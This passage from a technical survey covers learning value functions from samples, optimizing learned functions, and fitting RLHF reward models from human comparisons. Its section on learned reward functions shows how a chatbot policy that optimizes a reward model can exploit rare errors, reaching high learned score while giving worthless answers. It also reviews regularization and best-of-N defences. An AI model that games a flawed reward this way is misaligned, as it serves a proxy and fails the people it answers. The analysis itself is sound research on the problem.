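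Another way to break up a function is Fourier analysis, which uses a term for each group of items that equals +1 if a bundle contains an even number of the group's items and −1 if it contains an odd number. In a social network, for example, the value of a set of people could be the total strength of their ties to everyone outside it. A tie counts only if exactly one of its two people is in the set, so this function needs only a constant and a term for each pair. For 100 people, that is 4,951 terms, and the same counting argument gives exact values for most sets after about 49,510 examples. The function is submodular, but Balcan and Harvey's general algorithm would not cover it because it is not monotone. Its value drops to zero once the set includes everyone.

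In general, the analyst has to know which terms can be non-zero. Balcan and colleagues prove that if only a few of these terms are non-zero, the number of examples needed can depend on those few instead of the full list. However, the computing time then grows exponentially with the number of non-zero terms.

Some functions have a simple structure because the buyer uses only a few items at a time. The earlier traveller picks the destination with the highest total value. *Learning Valuation Functions* considers the case where each destination has at most R attractions, so any set of attractions is worth at most R times as much as its best member. This suggests a simple algorithm, which scores each item by the lowest value of any training bundle that contains it, then values a new bundle at the highest score among its items.

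For example, suppose dining and the beach together are worth 3, skiing alone is worth 2, and dining and skiing together are worth 4. The algorithm scores dining at 3, skiing at 2 and the beach at 3. It then values dining and skiing together at 3, which is within a factor of 2 of their true value of 4.

In general, the factor is slightly more than R. With 100 items, values from $1 to $1,000, ε = 10% and a factor of 1.1R, the bound is about 4,300 examples, ignoring constants. The same reasoning applies to a traveller who needs one flight, one hotel and one rental car and uses only the best of each. With three needs, the factor is about 3, even if there are thousands of flights and hotels.

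The earlier result for the largest of R additive functions also has a version for comparisons. Using groups of up to L items, the learner achieves a separation of about R^(1/L), and the number of examples grows like n^L/ε³.

### Functions with one unknown number

The strongest assumption is that the analyst knows the whole function except for one number. Economists use such a family, the power means, to describe how a planner weighs the interests of different people. If a policy gives d people the positive levels of well-being u₁ to u_d, its social welfare is

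((u₁^p + … + u_d^p)/d)^(1/p).

The unknown p measures concern for the worse off. At p = 1, the formula is the ordinary average. When p is below 1, returns to well-being diminish, so an extra unit counts for more if it goes to someone who has less. As p falls towards minus infinity, only the worst-off person matters. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but its limit there is the geometric mean.

A single exact value can identify p. Suppose a policy gives two people well-being of 1 and 4. Its welfare is 2.5 at p = 1, 2 at p = 0 and 1.6 at p = −1. In general, the power mean rises with p unless everyone is equally well off, so only one p matches the planner's stated value.

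A comparison gives a range for p. For example, a planner who prefers that policy to one that gives both people 2 must have p above 0. With more people, the preference between two policies can change several times as p varies, but at most 2d − 2 times for d people, because the policies are compared by sums of p-th powers. The counting argument used earlier for exponential discounting shows that the VC dimension therefore grows only like log d. For 100 people it is at most 12, so about 150 comparisons are enough for ε = 10% and 95% confidence, ignoring constants.

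This advantage disappears if the planner gives some people more weight than others and the weights are unknown. There are then 100 weights to learn, and the VC dimension is at least 99, as it was for payment plans with unrestricted weights. The analyst also has to know each person's well-being on a common scale, which may be harder to obtain than the comparisons.

### When items enter bundles independently

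These assumptions all restrict the value function, but one can instead restrict the distribution of bundles. Feldman and Vondrák stress that the general lower bounds rely on a very specific distribution, concentrated on a sparse list of bundles. Learning is much easier under a product distribution, in which each item appears in a bundle independently of the others.

Diminishing returns help because they make values cluster around their mean. If a monotone submodular function is never negative and no item adds more than 1, the variance of its value under a product distribution is at most the mean. With a mean of 100, the standard deviation is at most 10, whether there are 200 items or two million. Without diminishing returns, the usual bound allows a standard deviation of about √n, which is about 1,400 for two million items.

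Balcan and Harvey use this clustering in a simple algorithm, which assumes that no item adds more than 1 and that no bundle has a value strictly between 0 and 1. If the average value of the training bundles is at least 11,250·log(1/ε), the algorithm predicts a quarter of that average for every bundle. Otherwise it predicts 0 for any bundle whose items have all appeared in training bundles worth 0, and 1 for every other bundle.

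The guaranteed factor is K·log(1/ε), with K = 26,000. It does not grow with n, the number of items, but it is about 60,000 when ε = 10%. The general factor of √(n + 1) is smaller unless there are more than about 3.6 billion items. Predicting that every bundle with any value is worth 1 is within a factor of n, so with fewer than about 60,000 items the theorem gives a weaker guarantee than this trivial prediction. The guarantee is better if the analyst knows beforehand that the mean is large. With ε = 10% and a mean of at least about 24,300, the factor is 8, and 48 examples give 95% confidence.

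In this case, the algorithm achieves a factor of 8 instead of √n by giving the same prediction for every bundle. This meets the PMAC definition because nearly all bundles have similar values, but it is useless for deciding which of two bundles is better.

Clustering also applies to the rank functions behind the lower bound. Balcan and Harvey prove that if each item on its own has rank 1, the rank of most bundles of a given size is within a factor proportional to log(1/ε) of a concave function that depends only on the size. This is compatible with the lower bound because the carefully chosen list of bundles on which ranks are completely unpredictable contains only a tiny fraction of all bundles.

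Feldman and Vondrák obtain more informative predictions under the uniform distribution, where each item has a 50% chance of being in a bundle. They show that any submodular function with values between 0 and 1 is close to a function that depends on only a few items. For a root-mean-square error of ε, the number of items needed is proportional to (1/ε²)·log(1/ε), however large n is.

For a monotone function, their proof picks the important items one at a time. It adds an item if the item's contribution to a small random selection of those already chosen exceeds a set threshold more than half the time. There can't be many such items, because otherwise their combined contribution would exceed 1. Each remaining item contributes little to most bundles, so the values cluster again and the proof can replace the effect of these items with an average.

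Assuming diminishing returns makes a large difference here. Submodular functions need only slightly more items than additive functions, which can already require a number proportional to 1/ε², whereas some XOS functions require a number that grows exponentially with 1/ε. Under arbitrary distributions, however, the best known guarantees for submodular and XOS functions are almost the same.

The constants are again large. With ε = 0.1, the proof's bound is about 1.3 million items, more than most problems have. The result may be more useful for coarse ratings. If values are whole numbers from 0 to k, then a function that depends on only about k·log(k/ε) items is exactly right on all but a fraction ε of bundles. For ratings from 0 to 4 and ε = 10%, that is about 21 items, ignoring constants.

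Feldman and Vondrák also give an algorithm that learns any non-negative submodular function to within a factor of 1 + γ on most bundles. The number of examples it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of items, but exponentially with roughly 1/(εγ)². When ε and γ are both 0.1, the exponent is around 10,000, so with 100 items the bound far exceeds the number of possible bundles. They cite an earlier lower bound showing that some exponential dependence on the accuracy is unavoidable, even if the learner can choose which bundles to evaluate.

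Few real datasets resemble the uniform distribution. To match it, a shop with 100 products would need customers who typically bought about 50 of them and were no more likely to buy sauce when they bought pasta.

### Checking the assumptions

A single violation refutes diminishing returns, but finding one takes the values of four related bundles, and a random sample from 2^100 possibilities will almost never contain all four. Feldman and Vondrák describe a test that uses uniformly random examples to distinguish submodular functions from functions that differ from every submodular function by at least ε on average. The test needs a number of examples exponential in roughly 1/ε², which makes it impractical when ε is small. An analyst who can ask questions would do better to request the four values directly. If more is always strictly better, noise-free comparisons can never refute the assumption,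 as shown earlier.

The data requirements in this table omit constants and logarithmic factors unless they give a specific number, and they refer to labelled values unless stated otherwise. The checks assume accurate answers.

| Assumption | Guarantee | Data needed | How to check or refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone with diminishing returns | Factor √(n + 1) on most bundles | n/ε random bundles | Look for an item that adds more to a larger bundle |
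| Curvature at most κ | Factor 1/(1 − κ) on every bundle | Values of the n single items | Calculate κ from 2n + 1 chosen bundles |
| Coverage function | Any factor above 1 on most bundles | Polynomial in n, with unlimited computing time | Refuted if singles minus pairs plus the triple is negative for any three items |
| Largest of R additive functions | Factor about R^(1/L) on most bundles | n^L/ε random bundles | Test predictions on new bundles |
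| At most R needs, each met by one item | Factor about R on most bundles | n/ε random bundles | Refuted if a bundle is worth more than R times its best item |
| Interactions among at most k items | Exact on most bundles | n^k/ε random bundles | For k = 2, refuted if singles minus pairs plus the triple is not zero |
| Known list of m Fourier terms | Exact on most bundles | m/ε random bundles | Refuted if no weights fit all the values |
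| Power mean with equal weights for d people | Correct on most comparisons | (log d)/ε comparisons | Refuted if swapping two people's outcomes changes the planner's preference |
| Product distribution, diminishing returns, no item adds more than 1, no value strictly between 0 and 1 | Factor 26,000·log(1/ε), or 8 if the mean is known to be large | n/ε random bundles, or 16·log(1/δ) in the second case | Test whether items occur independently |
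| Uniform distribution and diminishing returns | Factor 1 + γ on most bundles | log n times an exponential in 1/(εγ)² | Test whether each item occurs independently in half of the bundles |

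## Why an accurate value function can still lead to bad decisions

Most of the guarantees in the table above cover most bundles drawn from the distribution that produced the data. But someone who uses a learned value function to make a decision looks for the bundle with the highest learned value. That bundle may be unlike anything in the data, and the function may be badly wrong about it.

Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015) study this problem in *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples*. A learner sees polynomially many random bundles with their exact values, then has to choose a bundle of at most k items that achieves at least some fixed fraction of the best possible value. The learner has unlimited computing time and doesn't have to produce a value function. No learner could succeed under every distribution of bundles, since a distribution might produce only the empty set. Balkanski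 and colleagues therefore ask whether any distribution makes success possible.

For coverage functions, such as the number of different shows in a bundle of streaming services, none does. This is surprising because a learner with enough computing time can predict such a function's value almost perfectly on most bundles. And a learner that can ask for the value of any bundle can get at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value with a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the item that raises the value most.

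### Ten families of streaming services

The proof uses a case where the best items look the same in the data as others. Suppose there are ten families of 1,000 streaming services each, and a viewer can subscribe to at most 1,000 services. In one family, the good one, each service carries its own show, worth 1, and a show shared by the whole family, also worth 1. Each of the other nine families has a catalogue worth 4, and each service the viewer adds from that family supplies half of the catalogue value the viewer doesn't yet have.

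| Services bought from one family | Value if it is the good family | Value if it is another family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 4.0 |

If no training bundle contains more than two services from the same family, the data look the same whichever family is good. The learner can tell which services belong together, because two services are worth 3 if they come from the same family and 4 if they don't. But it has to guess which family to buy. If each family is equally likely to be the good one, any purchase includes on average at most 100 good services, worth about 101. The other nine families add at most 36, so the total is at most 137, less than 14% of the 1,001 that the whole good family is worth.

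A bundle with three services from one family would reveal the answer. Balkanski and colleagues therefore mix more patterns of overlap, so that the two columns agree for up to about log log n services. They also hide the families in a much larger ground set, so that bundles of moderate size almost never contain more than that many services from any one family.

Very large bundles would still reveal the good family, so the construction adds masking services. Suppose every show has 20,000 episodes, and each masking service picks an episode number at random and carries only that episode of every show. A bundle with enough masking services contains every episode of every show, so its value doesn't depend on which family is good. But masking services are a poor choice for the viewer, because 1,000 of them carry at most 5% of the episodes. Balkanski and colleagues choose the sizes so that almost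 every bundle in the data is either too small to be informative or completely masked.

With this construction, no learner can guarantee a fraction of the best value much larger than n^(−1/5). But the overlapping catalogues require exponentially many shows. If the number of shows is polynomial in n, the bound weakens to 2^(−Ω(√log n)), where Ω stands for an unspecified constant factor in the exponent. This still falls below any fixed fraction as n grows, but more slowly than any power of n.

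*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* restates the bound as 2^(−Ω(√n)), which can't be right. If we split all n items at random into groups of k, the groups' values add up to at least the value of the full set, because returns diminish. A random group is therefore worth at least about k/n of the best value on average, and k/n is far larger than 2^(−Ω(√n)) when n is large.

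The correct bound is also weak for ground sets of ordinary size. The version with polynomially many samples uses 2^(√(log₂ n)/2) families, which is about five for a million items and nine for a trillion. With five families, a random guess is right a fifth of the time.

Balkanski and colleagues note that their result holds even if the learner knows which shows each service carries and lacks only the values of the shows. By the counting argument used earlier for interactions among a few items, such a learner can soon calculate the exact value of nearly every new bundle drawn from the distribution, but it still can't find a good bundle to buy.

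### Finding the cheapest set

*Minimizing a Submodular Function from Samples* (Balkanski and Singer, 2017) shows that random data is no more useful for minimizing a submodular function than for maximizing one. This is true even though an algorithm that can request values can find the exact minimum of any submodular function in polynomial time, whereas maximizing one under a size limit is NP-hard.

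Their simplest example has n items, √n of which form a hidden set, so with 10,000 items the hidden set has 100. A bundle S costs 1/2 + |S|/20,000 unless it contains all 100 hidden items, in which case it costs the number of other items divided by 20,000. If each training bundle includes each item independently with probability 1/2, it contains the whole hidden set with probability 2^(−100). The formula 1/2 + |S|/20,000 therefore fits practically any sample perfectly. Minimizing that formula gives the empty set, which costs 1/2, but the hidden set costs 0.

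Balkanski and Singer again use masking items to extend the result to every distribution. When costs range from 0 to 1, no algorithm given polynomially many examples can guarantee a set whose cost is within much less than 1/2 of the minimum. Choosing between the empty set and the full set by coin flip comes within 1/2 on average, without any data. Yet a learner can predict the costs in this class to within an average error of ε from roughly n³ + n²/ε² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

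The problem also arises with convex functions. In *The Sample Complexity of Optimizing a Convex Function*, Balkanski and Singer (2017) prove that getting a non-trivial approximation to the minimum can take a number of examples exponential in the dimension, even if the function is PAC-learnable. They also identify some classes and distributions for which a polynomial number is enough.

### When random data is enough

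Curvature helps with decisions as well as predictions. Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2016), in *The Power of Optimization from Samples*, assume that training bundles are drawn uniformly from all sets of at most k items. Their algorithm estimates how much each item adds to a random bundle by taking the average value of k-item bundles that include the item and subtracting the average value of (k − 1)-item bundles that don't. It then returns the k items with the highest estimates or a random bundle, whichever has the higher estimated value.

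For a monotone submodular function with curvature c, this algorithm gets at least (1 − c)/(1 + c − c²) of the best value, apart from a term that vanishes as n grows. No algorithm can guarantee more from this kind of data. At c = 0.5, the guarantee is 40% of the best value.

An analyst who can choose which bundles to value does better with far less data. By the definition of curvature, the k items with the highest separate values are together worth at least 1 − c of the best value, or 50% at c = 0.5, and finding them requires only the values of the n single items. The greedy algorithm raises that guarantee to about 79% if it can request values as it goes. The proof for random bundles uses n⁸ examples, which is 10¹⁶ for 100 items.

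Balkanski and colleagues illustrate the gap between predicting values and choosing well with 100,000 items, of which 100 are good and 1,000 are bad. Each good item adds 1 to a bundle's value. Each of the first ten bad items also adds 1, but any further bad item adds only 1 − c. The remaining items add nothing. A random bundle of 100 items contains about one good or bad item, so the data never show that bad items add less after the tenth.

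Maximizing Balcan and Harvey's constant prediction for independent items amounts to picking at random, which here gives a value of about 1 out of a possible 100. The algorithm based on estimated contributions finds the 1,100 useful items but can't tell the good ones from the bad. If it picks 100 of them at random, it gets about 9 good ones and a total value of about 60 when c is 0.5.

But random bundles can't confirm that the curvature is low. Suppose one function values each of 100 good items at 1, and a second function is identical except that it stops rising after the first ten good items. The first has curvature 0 and the second has curvature 1, but they agree on every bundle with at most ten good items. The analyst has to know the curvature from another source.

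With n items and no limit on curvature, the best guarantee for monotone submodular functions is about n^(−1/4) of the best value, and even that requires a well-chosen distribution. For 10,000 items, this is 10%, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### Accuracy along the optimizer's path

One way to guarantee good decisions is to require accuracy on every bundle. Balkanski and colleagues show that, with n items, running the greedy algorithm on a learned function gets about 63% of the best value if the function is everywhere within a factor of 1 ± 1/n² of a monotone submodular function. For 100 items, the error can be at most 0.01%. Somewhat larger errors can make good optimization impossible in general, although *Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions* (2024) shows that a constant relative error is tolerable when curvature is bounded.

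A value function doesn't always have to be accurate everywhere to lead to good decisions. If a bundle is worth as much as its best item, the learner only has to find that item. It may never learn the values of poor items, because the bundles containing them also contain better ones, but this doesn't affect the choice.

*Rethinking Learnability* proposes a condition between these extremes, called algorithm-dependent learnability. The learned function must be within a factor of 1 ± β of the true value on every set that a particular optimizer evaluates when run on the learned function. To choose 10 items out of 100, the greedy algorithm evaluates 955 of the 2^100 possible sets.

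Under this condition, *Rethinking Learnability* proves that the greedy algorithm gets at least the following share of the best value when the true function is monotone and submodular:

| Largest error on the sets visited (β) | Choosing 10 items | Choosing 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 63% |
| 1% | 59% | 31% |
| 10% | 30% | 4% |

The guarantee weakens with larger bundles because the greedy algorithm compares small gains. When a bundle already has many items, the next one may add only 1% to its value, so a 1% error in the totals can hide which item is best. The guarantee is useful only if β is small compared with 1/k.

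A similar result holds for submodular functions that can fall as items are added, when the set can be any size. The optimizer is local search, which starts from the best single item and adds or removes one item at a time as long as the improvement is large enough. It then returns the resulting set or its complement, whichever is better. With exact values, it is guaranteed to get about a third of the best possible value. With 100 items, errors of 0.1% in the values along the search path reduce the guarantee to about 29%, and errors of 1% reduce it to about 14%.

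Gradient descent on a convex function uses gradients instead of values, so only the gradients along its path have to be accurate. If each gradient is wrong by at most ζ and the domain has diameter D, the errors add about ζD to the function's final value.

Nobody knows the path in advance because it depends on the learned function, and an analyst who could obtain the true values of the 955 sets on it would have little need for a learned function. *Rethinking Learnability* acknowledges that the path is unavailable in practice. Its theorems also assume that a learner meets the condition, without showing which kinds of data make this possible. Balkanski and colleagues proved that, for coverage functions, no algorithm can always get a constant fraction of the best value from random data. This means no learner can always keep the errors well below 1/k from such data, because the greedy algorithm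 would then get that fraction.

The paper's method builds artificial paths from the existing data by linking nearby options from worse to better, then trains a model to continue those paths. The method had the best average rank among 25 methods on five standard design tasks, but the paper presents the theorems as motivation for it, not as proof that it works.

Two other approaches change the problem. *Rethinking Learnability* describes work by Chen and colleagues in which the data include the elements each bundle covers as well as its total value. For coverage functions, this makes it possible to achieve a constant fraction of the best value under some assumptions about the distribution. Rosenfeld and colleagues compare the chosen option only with a random sample of alternatives. A class of functions is optimizable in this sense exactly when it is PMAC-learnable. A buyer choosing among a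 few randomly drawn bundles can therefore rely on the usual guarantees much more than one searching through all possible bundles.

### Low error and high regret in reward functions

Reward functions have the same weakness. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) examines how much regret a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each situation, can have if it is optimal for a learned reward function. The learned function's average error on the data distribution is at most ε, measured as a fraction of the range of true rewards.

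If every action in every situation has some chance of appearing in the data, a small enough bound ε on the learned function's average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed ε above zero, some data distributions allow high regret. This happens when the situations and actions that some bad policy leads to make up less than a fraction ε of the data. The learned function can then greatly overrate that policy while its average error stays below ε.

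For example, suppose a chatbot can give 10,000 different answers to a question, with true scores from 0 to 1. If all the answers are equally common in the data, an average error of ε could come entirely from one answer whose error is 10,000ε. Keeping regret below 0.1 could therefore require an average error below 0.00001.

Choosing a better data distribution has limited benefits when many answers are bad. If more than 1,000 answers have a true score of 0, every distribution gives at least one of them less than 0.1% of the data. A reward model that wrongly ranked this answer first could have an average error of only about 0.1%, but a chatbot that maximized the learned score would always give that worthless answer.

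### What regularization changes

When developers train a policy to maximize a learned reward, they usually add a penalty for moving away from a base policy. The penalty is typically λ times the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the base probability of each answer by exp(reward/λ), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Fluri and colleagues show that regret can still be high under this kind of penalty.

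Suppose one answer is worth 0 and has a base probability of one in a million, while every other answer is worth 1 and has a learned score of 1. If λ is 0.1 and the worthless answer has a learned score of 2, the policy gives that answer about 2% of the time. If its learned score is 3, the policy gives it 99.8% of the time, because scoring 2 points above the other answers multiplies its odds by e^20, or about 485 million. Even then, the average error on answers from the base policy is only 0.000003.

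Whether optimizing a learned reward leads to bad decisions depends on how quickly large errors become rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, where very large errors are extremely unlikely, from heavy-tailed ones. With light-tailed errors, the best policy can reach arbitrarily high true value as the KL penalty weakens. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies get arbitrarily high learned reward but have no more true value than the base model. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

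A different penalty can tie the policy more closely to average error. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes one based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster when a policy gives high probability to answers that the base policy rarely gives. In the example, always giving the worthless answer has a KL divergence of about 14 from the base policy but a chi-squared divergence of about a million. With λ still at 0.1 and a learned score of 3, replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence lowers the probability of the worthless answer from 99.8% to about 1 in 90,000. However, the same penalty would also suppress an excellent answer that the base policy rarely gives.

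In tasks with many steps, the choice of what the penalty compares also matters, because a small change in how often a policy takes some action can lead it into very different situations later. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that penalizing changes in action probabilities generally can't guarantee any improvement in true reward. Penalizing changes in how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there can give such a guarantee, and it consistently worked better in the paper's five test environments. The two penalties are the same when the task has only one step, as in the chatbot example.

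These penalties are a form of pessimism, which treats an option as less attractive when there is little data about it. A policy that maximizes the learned reward needs data that cover every policy it might choose. In *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), a pessimistic policy has regret of at most 2γ√(C* − 1), where γ bounds the estimation error and C* is larger when the data cover the best policy less well. If γ is 0.02 and C* is 26, regret is at most 0.2, however poorly the data cover other policies. But using this method requires knowing γ and how well the data cover each candidate policy. With comparisons, coverage also depends on how well the compared pairs connect the options.

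A simpler restriction is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the base policy and returns the one with the highest learned score. With N = 16, the worthless answer from the example appears among the candidates about once in 62,500 attempts, but with N = 1,000,000 it appears 63% of the time. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a regret bound for this method that grows with the reward model's largest error, not its average error. The paper also studies a softer version that chooses among the N answers at random, favouring higher scores, and finds that it can reduce the damage when the reward model is poor.

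## Fitting a reward model to human comparisons

Most reward models for chatbots come from human comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a language model on examples of good answers. They then fit a reward model to people's preferences and train the language model to give answers with high scores. Fitting the reward model takes four steps:

1. A language model writes two responses to each of many prompts.
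2. A person reads each pair and marks the better response.
3. Developers take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the response's score.
4. They adjust this model to minimize the average of −log σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(gap) is the probability that a person prefers the chosen response, so the last step finds the scores that make the observed labels most likely. Suppose 100 people compare two answers to a question about boiling eggs, and 73 prefer the first. A score gap of 1 predicts that 73% will prefer the first answer and gives an average loss of 0.58. A gap of 0 gives 0.69 and a gap of 2 gives 0.67, so the fitted gap is about 1. Real datasets often have only one label per pair, so the model has to estimate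 preference probabilities by pooling similar pairs.

Comparisons leave a constant in the scores undetermined. Because people only compare responses to the same prompt, that constant can be different for every prompt. A response that scores 3 on one prompt may therefore be worse than one that scores 2 on another. *Pointwise or Pairwise* points out that this doesn't affect the best policy under a KL penalty, which depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt. The constant would matter if a developer hid every response with a score below zero.

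### How many comparisons a linear reward needs

The theory usually treats everything below the last layer as fixed. That part of the network turns a prompt and a response into a list of d numbers, called features, and the score is a weighted sum of them. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved the basic bound for this case in 2023. As Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) restate it in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, the weights fitted to n comparisons satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

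root-mean-square error in the score gaps ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where C is a constant and the average is over the training pairs. The squared error therefore shrinks like d/n, and no method can improve on that rate without further assumptions. With 2,048 features, an error of 0.1 takes about 205,000 comparisons, ignoring constants. An error of that size would change a predicted preference of 73% by about two percentage points.

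The bound covers only the differences that occur in the training pairs. If no pair differs in politeness, a wrong weight on politeness doesn't count as an error. In general, the weights can be less accurate than the gaps by a factor of 1/√λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix that describes how the features vary across pairs. If λ is 0.01, the weights can be 10 times less accurate, and making up for that takes 100 times as many comparisons.

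An annotator can also rank several responses at once. The usual model treats the ranking as a series of choices in which the annotator picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on, each time with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. For three responses with scores 2, 1 and 0, the chance of ranking them in that order is about 67% × 73%, or 49%. Each pair within the ranking still follows Bradley-Terry with the same scores, so a developer can split rankings into pairs and fit them as before. But the pairs from one ranking aren't independent. Four responses form six pairs, and six separate comparisons could have 64 possible sets of answers, but four responses can be ranked in only 24 ways. Counting every pair as a new example would therefore overstate the amount of information in the data.

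### When only a few features matter

In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) assume that only k of the d weights are non-zero, because a smartphone buyer, for example, may decide on price, camera and interface design alone. They prove that the best possible squared error is then about (k/n)·log(d/k) instead of d/n.

Fitting the weights separately for every possible set of k features and keeping the best fit reaches this rate, but it would take far too long. The practical alternative adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values (an ℓ1 penalty), which pushes many weights to exactly zero. The table shows what each method needs for a gap error of 0.1 when 100 of 2,048 features matter, ignoring constants.

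| Method | Bound on squared error | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption about the weights | d/n | 205,000 |
| Search over all sets of k features | (k/n)·log(d/k) | 30,000 |
| ℓ1 penalty, features not too closely related | (k/n)·log d | 76,000 |
| ℓ1 penalty, no condition on the features | √((k/n)·log d) | 7.6 million |

The guarantee in the third row requires that, in the training pairs, no small group of features can be nearly reproduced from the others. Without that condition, the guarantee for the penalty is worse than the guarantee for ignoring sparsity once there are about 5,500 comparisons or more. The constants are also large. Even if score gaps never exceed 1, the theorem behind the third row requires about 570 million comparisons, so these bounds are more useful for comparing methods than for planning a dataset.

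Yao and colleagues also tested the penalty on real preference data. When they froze a language model with 2,048 features and trained only the last layer, the penalty improved test accuracy by at least 3% on one dataset, and it helped at every sample size on both datasets. When they trained the whole network and penalized only the last layer, the gain was 0.9%.

These gains don't establish that human preferences depend on few features. The baseline had no penalty, so any method that discourages overfitting might have helped. The share of non-zero weights also rose from about 4.5% (roughly 90 features) with 800 comparisons to 7.5% (roughly 150) with 3,200. If a fixed set of features drove people's choices, the share should eventually level off, and the experiment doesn't show whether it does.

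### Predicting preferences without recovering the weights

Ge and colleagues study two of the goals described earlier, predicting which of two new options a person truly prefers and finding the weights behind the preferences. They assume that the features lie between 0 and 1 and that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

Suppose answers are described by their accuracy and brevity, and every pair in the data contains one answer that is both more accurate and briefer. Someone who cares only about accuracy would give the same labels as someone who cares only about brevity. If people never make mistakes, any weights predict these labels perfectly, including the labels of new pairs of the same kind, but no amount of such data can reveal the weights. Not knowing them would matter only when the learner had to compare an accurate, long answer with a brief, inaccurate one.

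Bradley-Terry noise makes the same pairs informative about the weights, as it did for the streaming viewer's values. If one answer is better by 0.8 in accuracy and by 0.2 in brevity, the person who cares about accuracy picks it 69% of the time and the person who cares about brevity picks it 55% of the time. This difference in choice rates is why the bound from Zhu and colleagues can cover weights.

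Noise makes the other goal, predicting true preferences, harder. If the two options in every pair differ in true value by 0.001, people pick the better one 50.025% of the time, and it takes about 24 million answers to tell which one is better with 95% confidence. Ge and colleagues use pairs with even smaller gaps to prove that no algorithm can efficiently predict true preferences for every distribution of pairs. Their proof applies to any noise that brings the choice smoothly towards 50–50 as the gap shrinks, including Bradley-Terry noise. This standard is strict, however, since the wrong option in the example is only 0.001 worse.

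Prediction becomes feasible again under two conditions. The first, the Tsybakov noise condition, limits how many pairs people judge almost at random. The share of pairs on which their probability of error is within t of one half must shrink at least as fast as some power of t. Under Bradley-Terry, such pairs have gaps below about 4t, so the condition holds if, for example, 10% of pairs have gaps below 0.2, 1% have gaps below 0.02, and so on. The second condition is that the features vary about equally in every direction, their distribution has no sharp peaks or holes near the centre, and extreme values are exponentially rare. A polynomial number of comparisons is then enough, although the theorem does not specify the polynomial's degree.

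A learner that can choose its own questions can recover the weights even from noise-free answers. With two features, it can ask whether an improvement of 0.5 in accuracy is better than an improvement of 0.5 in brevity. The answer shows whether the weight on accuracy is above one half. Each later question changes the trade-off to halve the remaining range, so ten questions narrow the weight to a range of about 0.001. Ge and colleagues extend this search to m features, using about m·log(√m/ε) questions to estimate the weights to within a distance ε. For 100 features and ε = 0.01, that is about 1,000 questions with a base-2 logarithm, ignoring constants.

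If the answers are noisy, the algorithm repeats each question and takes the majority. The number of repetitions is polynomial in m and 1/ε, but in the same example the proof's formula gives about 620 million per question, because the last questions involve gaps of only about 0.001. With random pairs, the linear rate gives about 6 million comparisons in total, ignoring constants, if the 100 features are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Ge and colleagues' theorem doesn't support their conclusion that choosing questions beats the linear rate under Bradley-Terry too. A developer who can choose pairs might do better to pick ones that vary in every feature and then fit all the answers together.

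The search also needs pairs of options that differ in exactly the required way. Such pairs are easy to construct for hypothetical products described by a few numbers. For chatbots, someone would have to write two responses whose features inside a neural network differ by a chosen amount, which Ge and colleagues acknowledge is difficult.

### What the scores mean when Bradley-Terry is wrong

These rates for noisy comparisons rely on the assumption that people's choices follow a known formula. Pukdee and colleagues instead start from the data and study what fitting a Bradley-Terry model recovers. Their basic quantity is the preference share, the fraction of comparisons between two responses that one of them wins.

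Preference shares fit Bradley-Terry only if the score gaps they imply add up. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, both gaps are 1, so the gap between A and C must be 2 and 88% must prefer A to C. Pukdee and colleagues show that the shares always fit if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from two separate distributions. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second. Conversely, any preference shares that fit Bradley-Terry could have come from such a pair of distributions.

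Some developers create data this way, with a strong model writing the "chosen" responses and a weak model writing the "rejected" ones. If the strong model gives a certain answer 6% of the time and the weak model gives it 2% of the time, the answer's score is log 3, or about 1.1. The score measures how typical the answer is of the strong model rather than the weak one, so a habit of the strong model that no reader values would raise it too. If the developer instead makes each chosen response by editing the rejected one, the two responses are no longer independent. Pukdee and colleagues treat this dependence as a sign that Bradley-Terry may not fit.

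When it doesn't fit, training still finds the closest Bradley-Terry model. Closeness here means the KL divergence between the true and predicted preference shares, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often each pair occurs in the data. The result can therefore depend on which pairs the developer collects. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. No scores can represent this cycle. The table shows what the model learns as the developer collects fewer comparisons of A and C:

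| How often A meets C, relative to each other pair | Predicted preference for A over B | Predicted preference for A over C |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 50% | 50% |
| A quarter as often | 60% | 69% |
| Never | 70% | 84% |

Only 30% of people actually prefer A to C. The data in the second row include comparisons that show this, but the more common pairs outweigh them.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data by adding cycles to preferences among 16 items while keeping the closest Bradley-Terry model unchanged. With about 131,000 comparisons, the learned scores were close to that model's scores whether or not the data contained cycles. But the predicted preference shares were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points with cycles and 2.8 points without them. More data would not remove all of the error that the cycles cause.

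### Margin and connectivity

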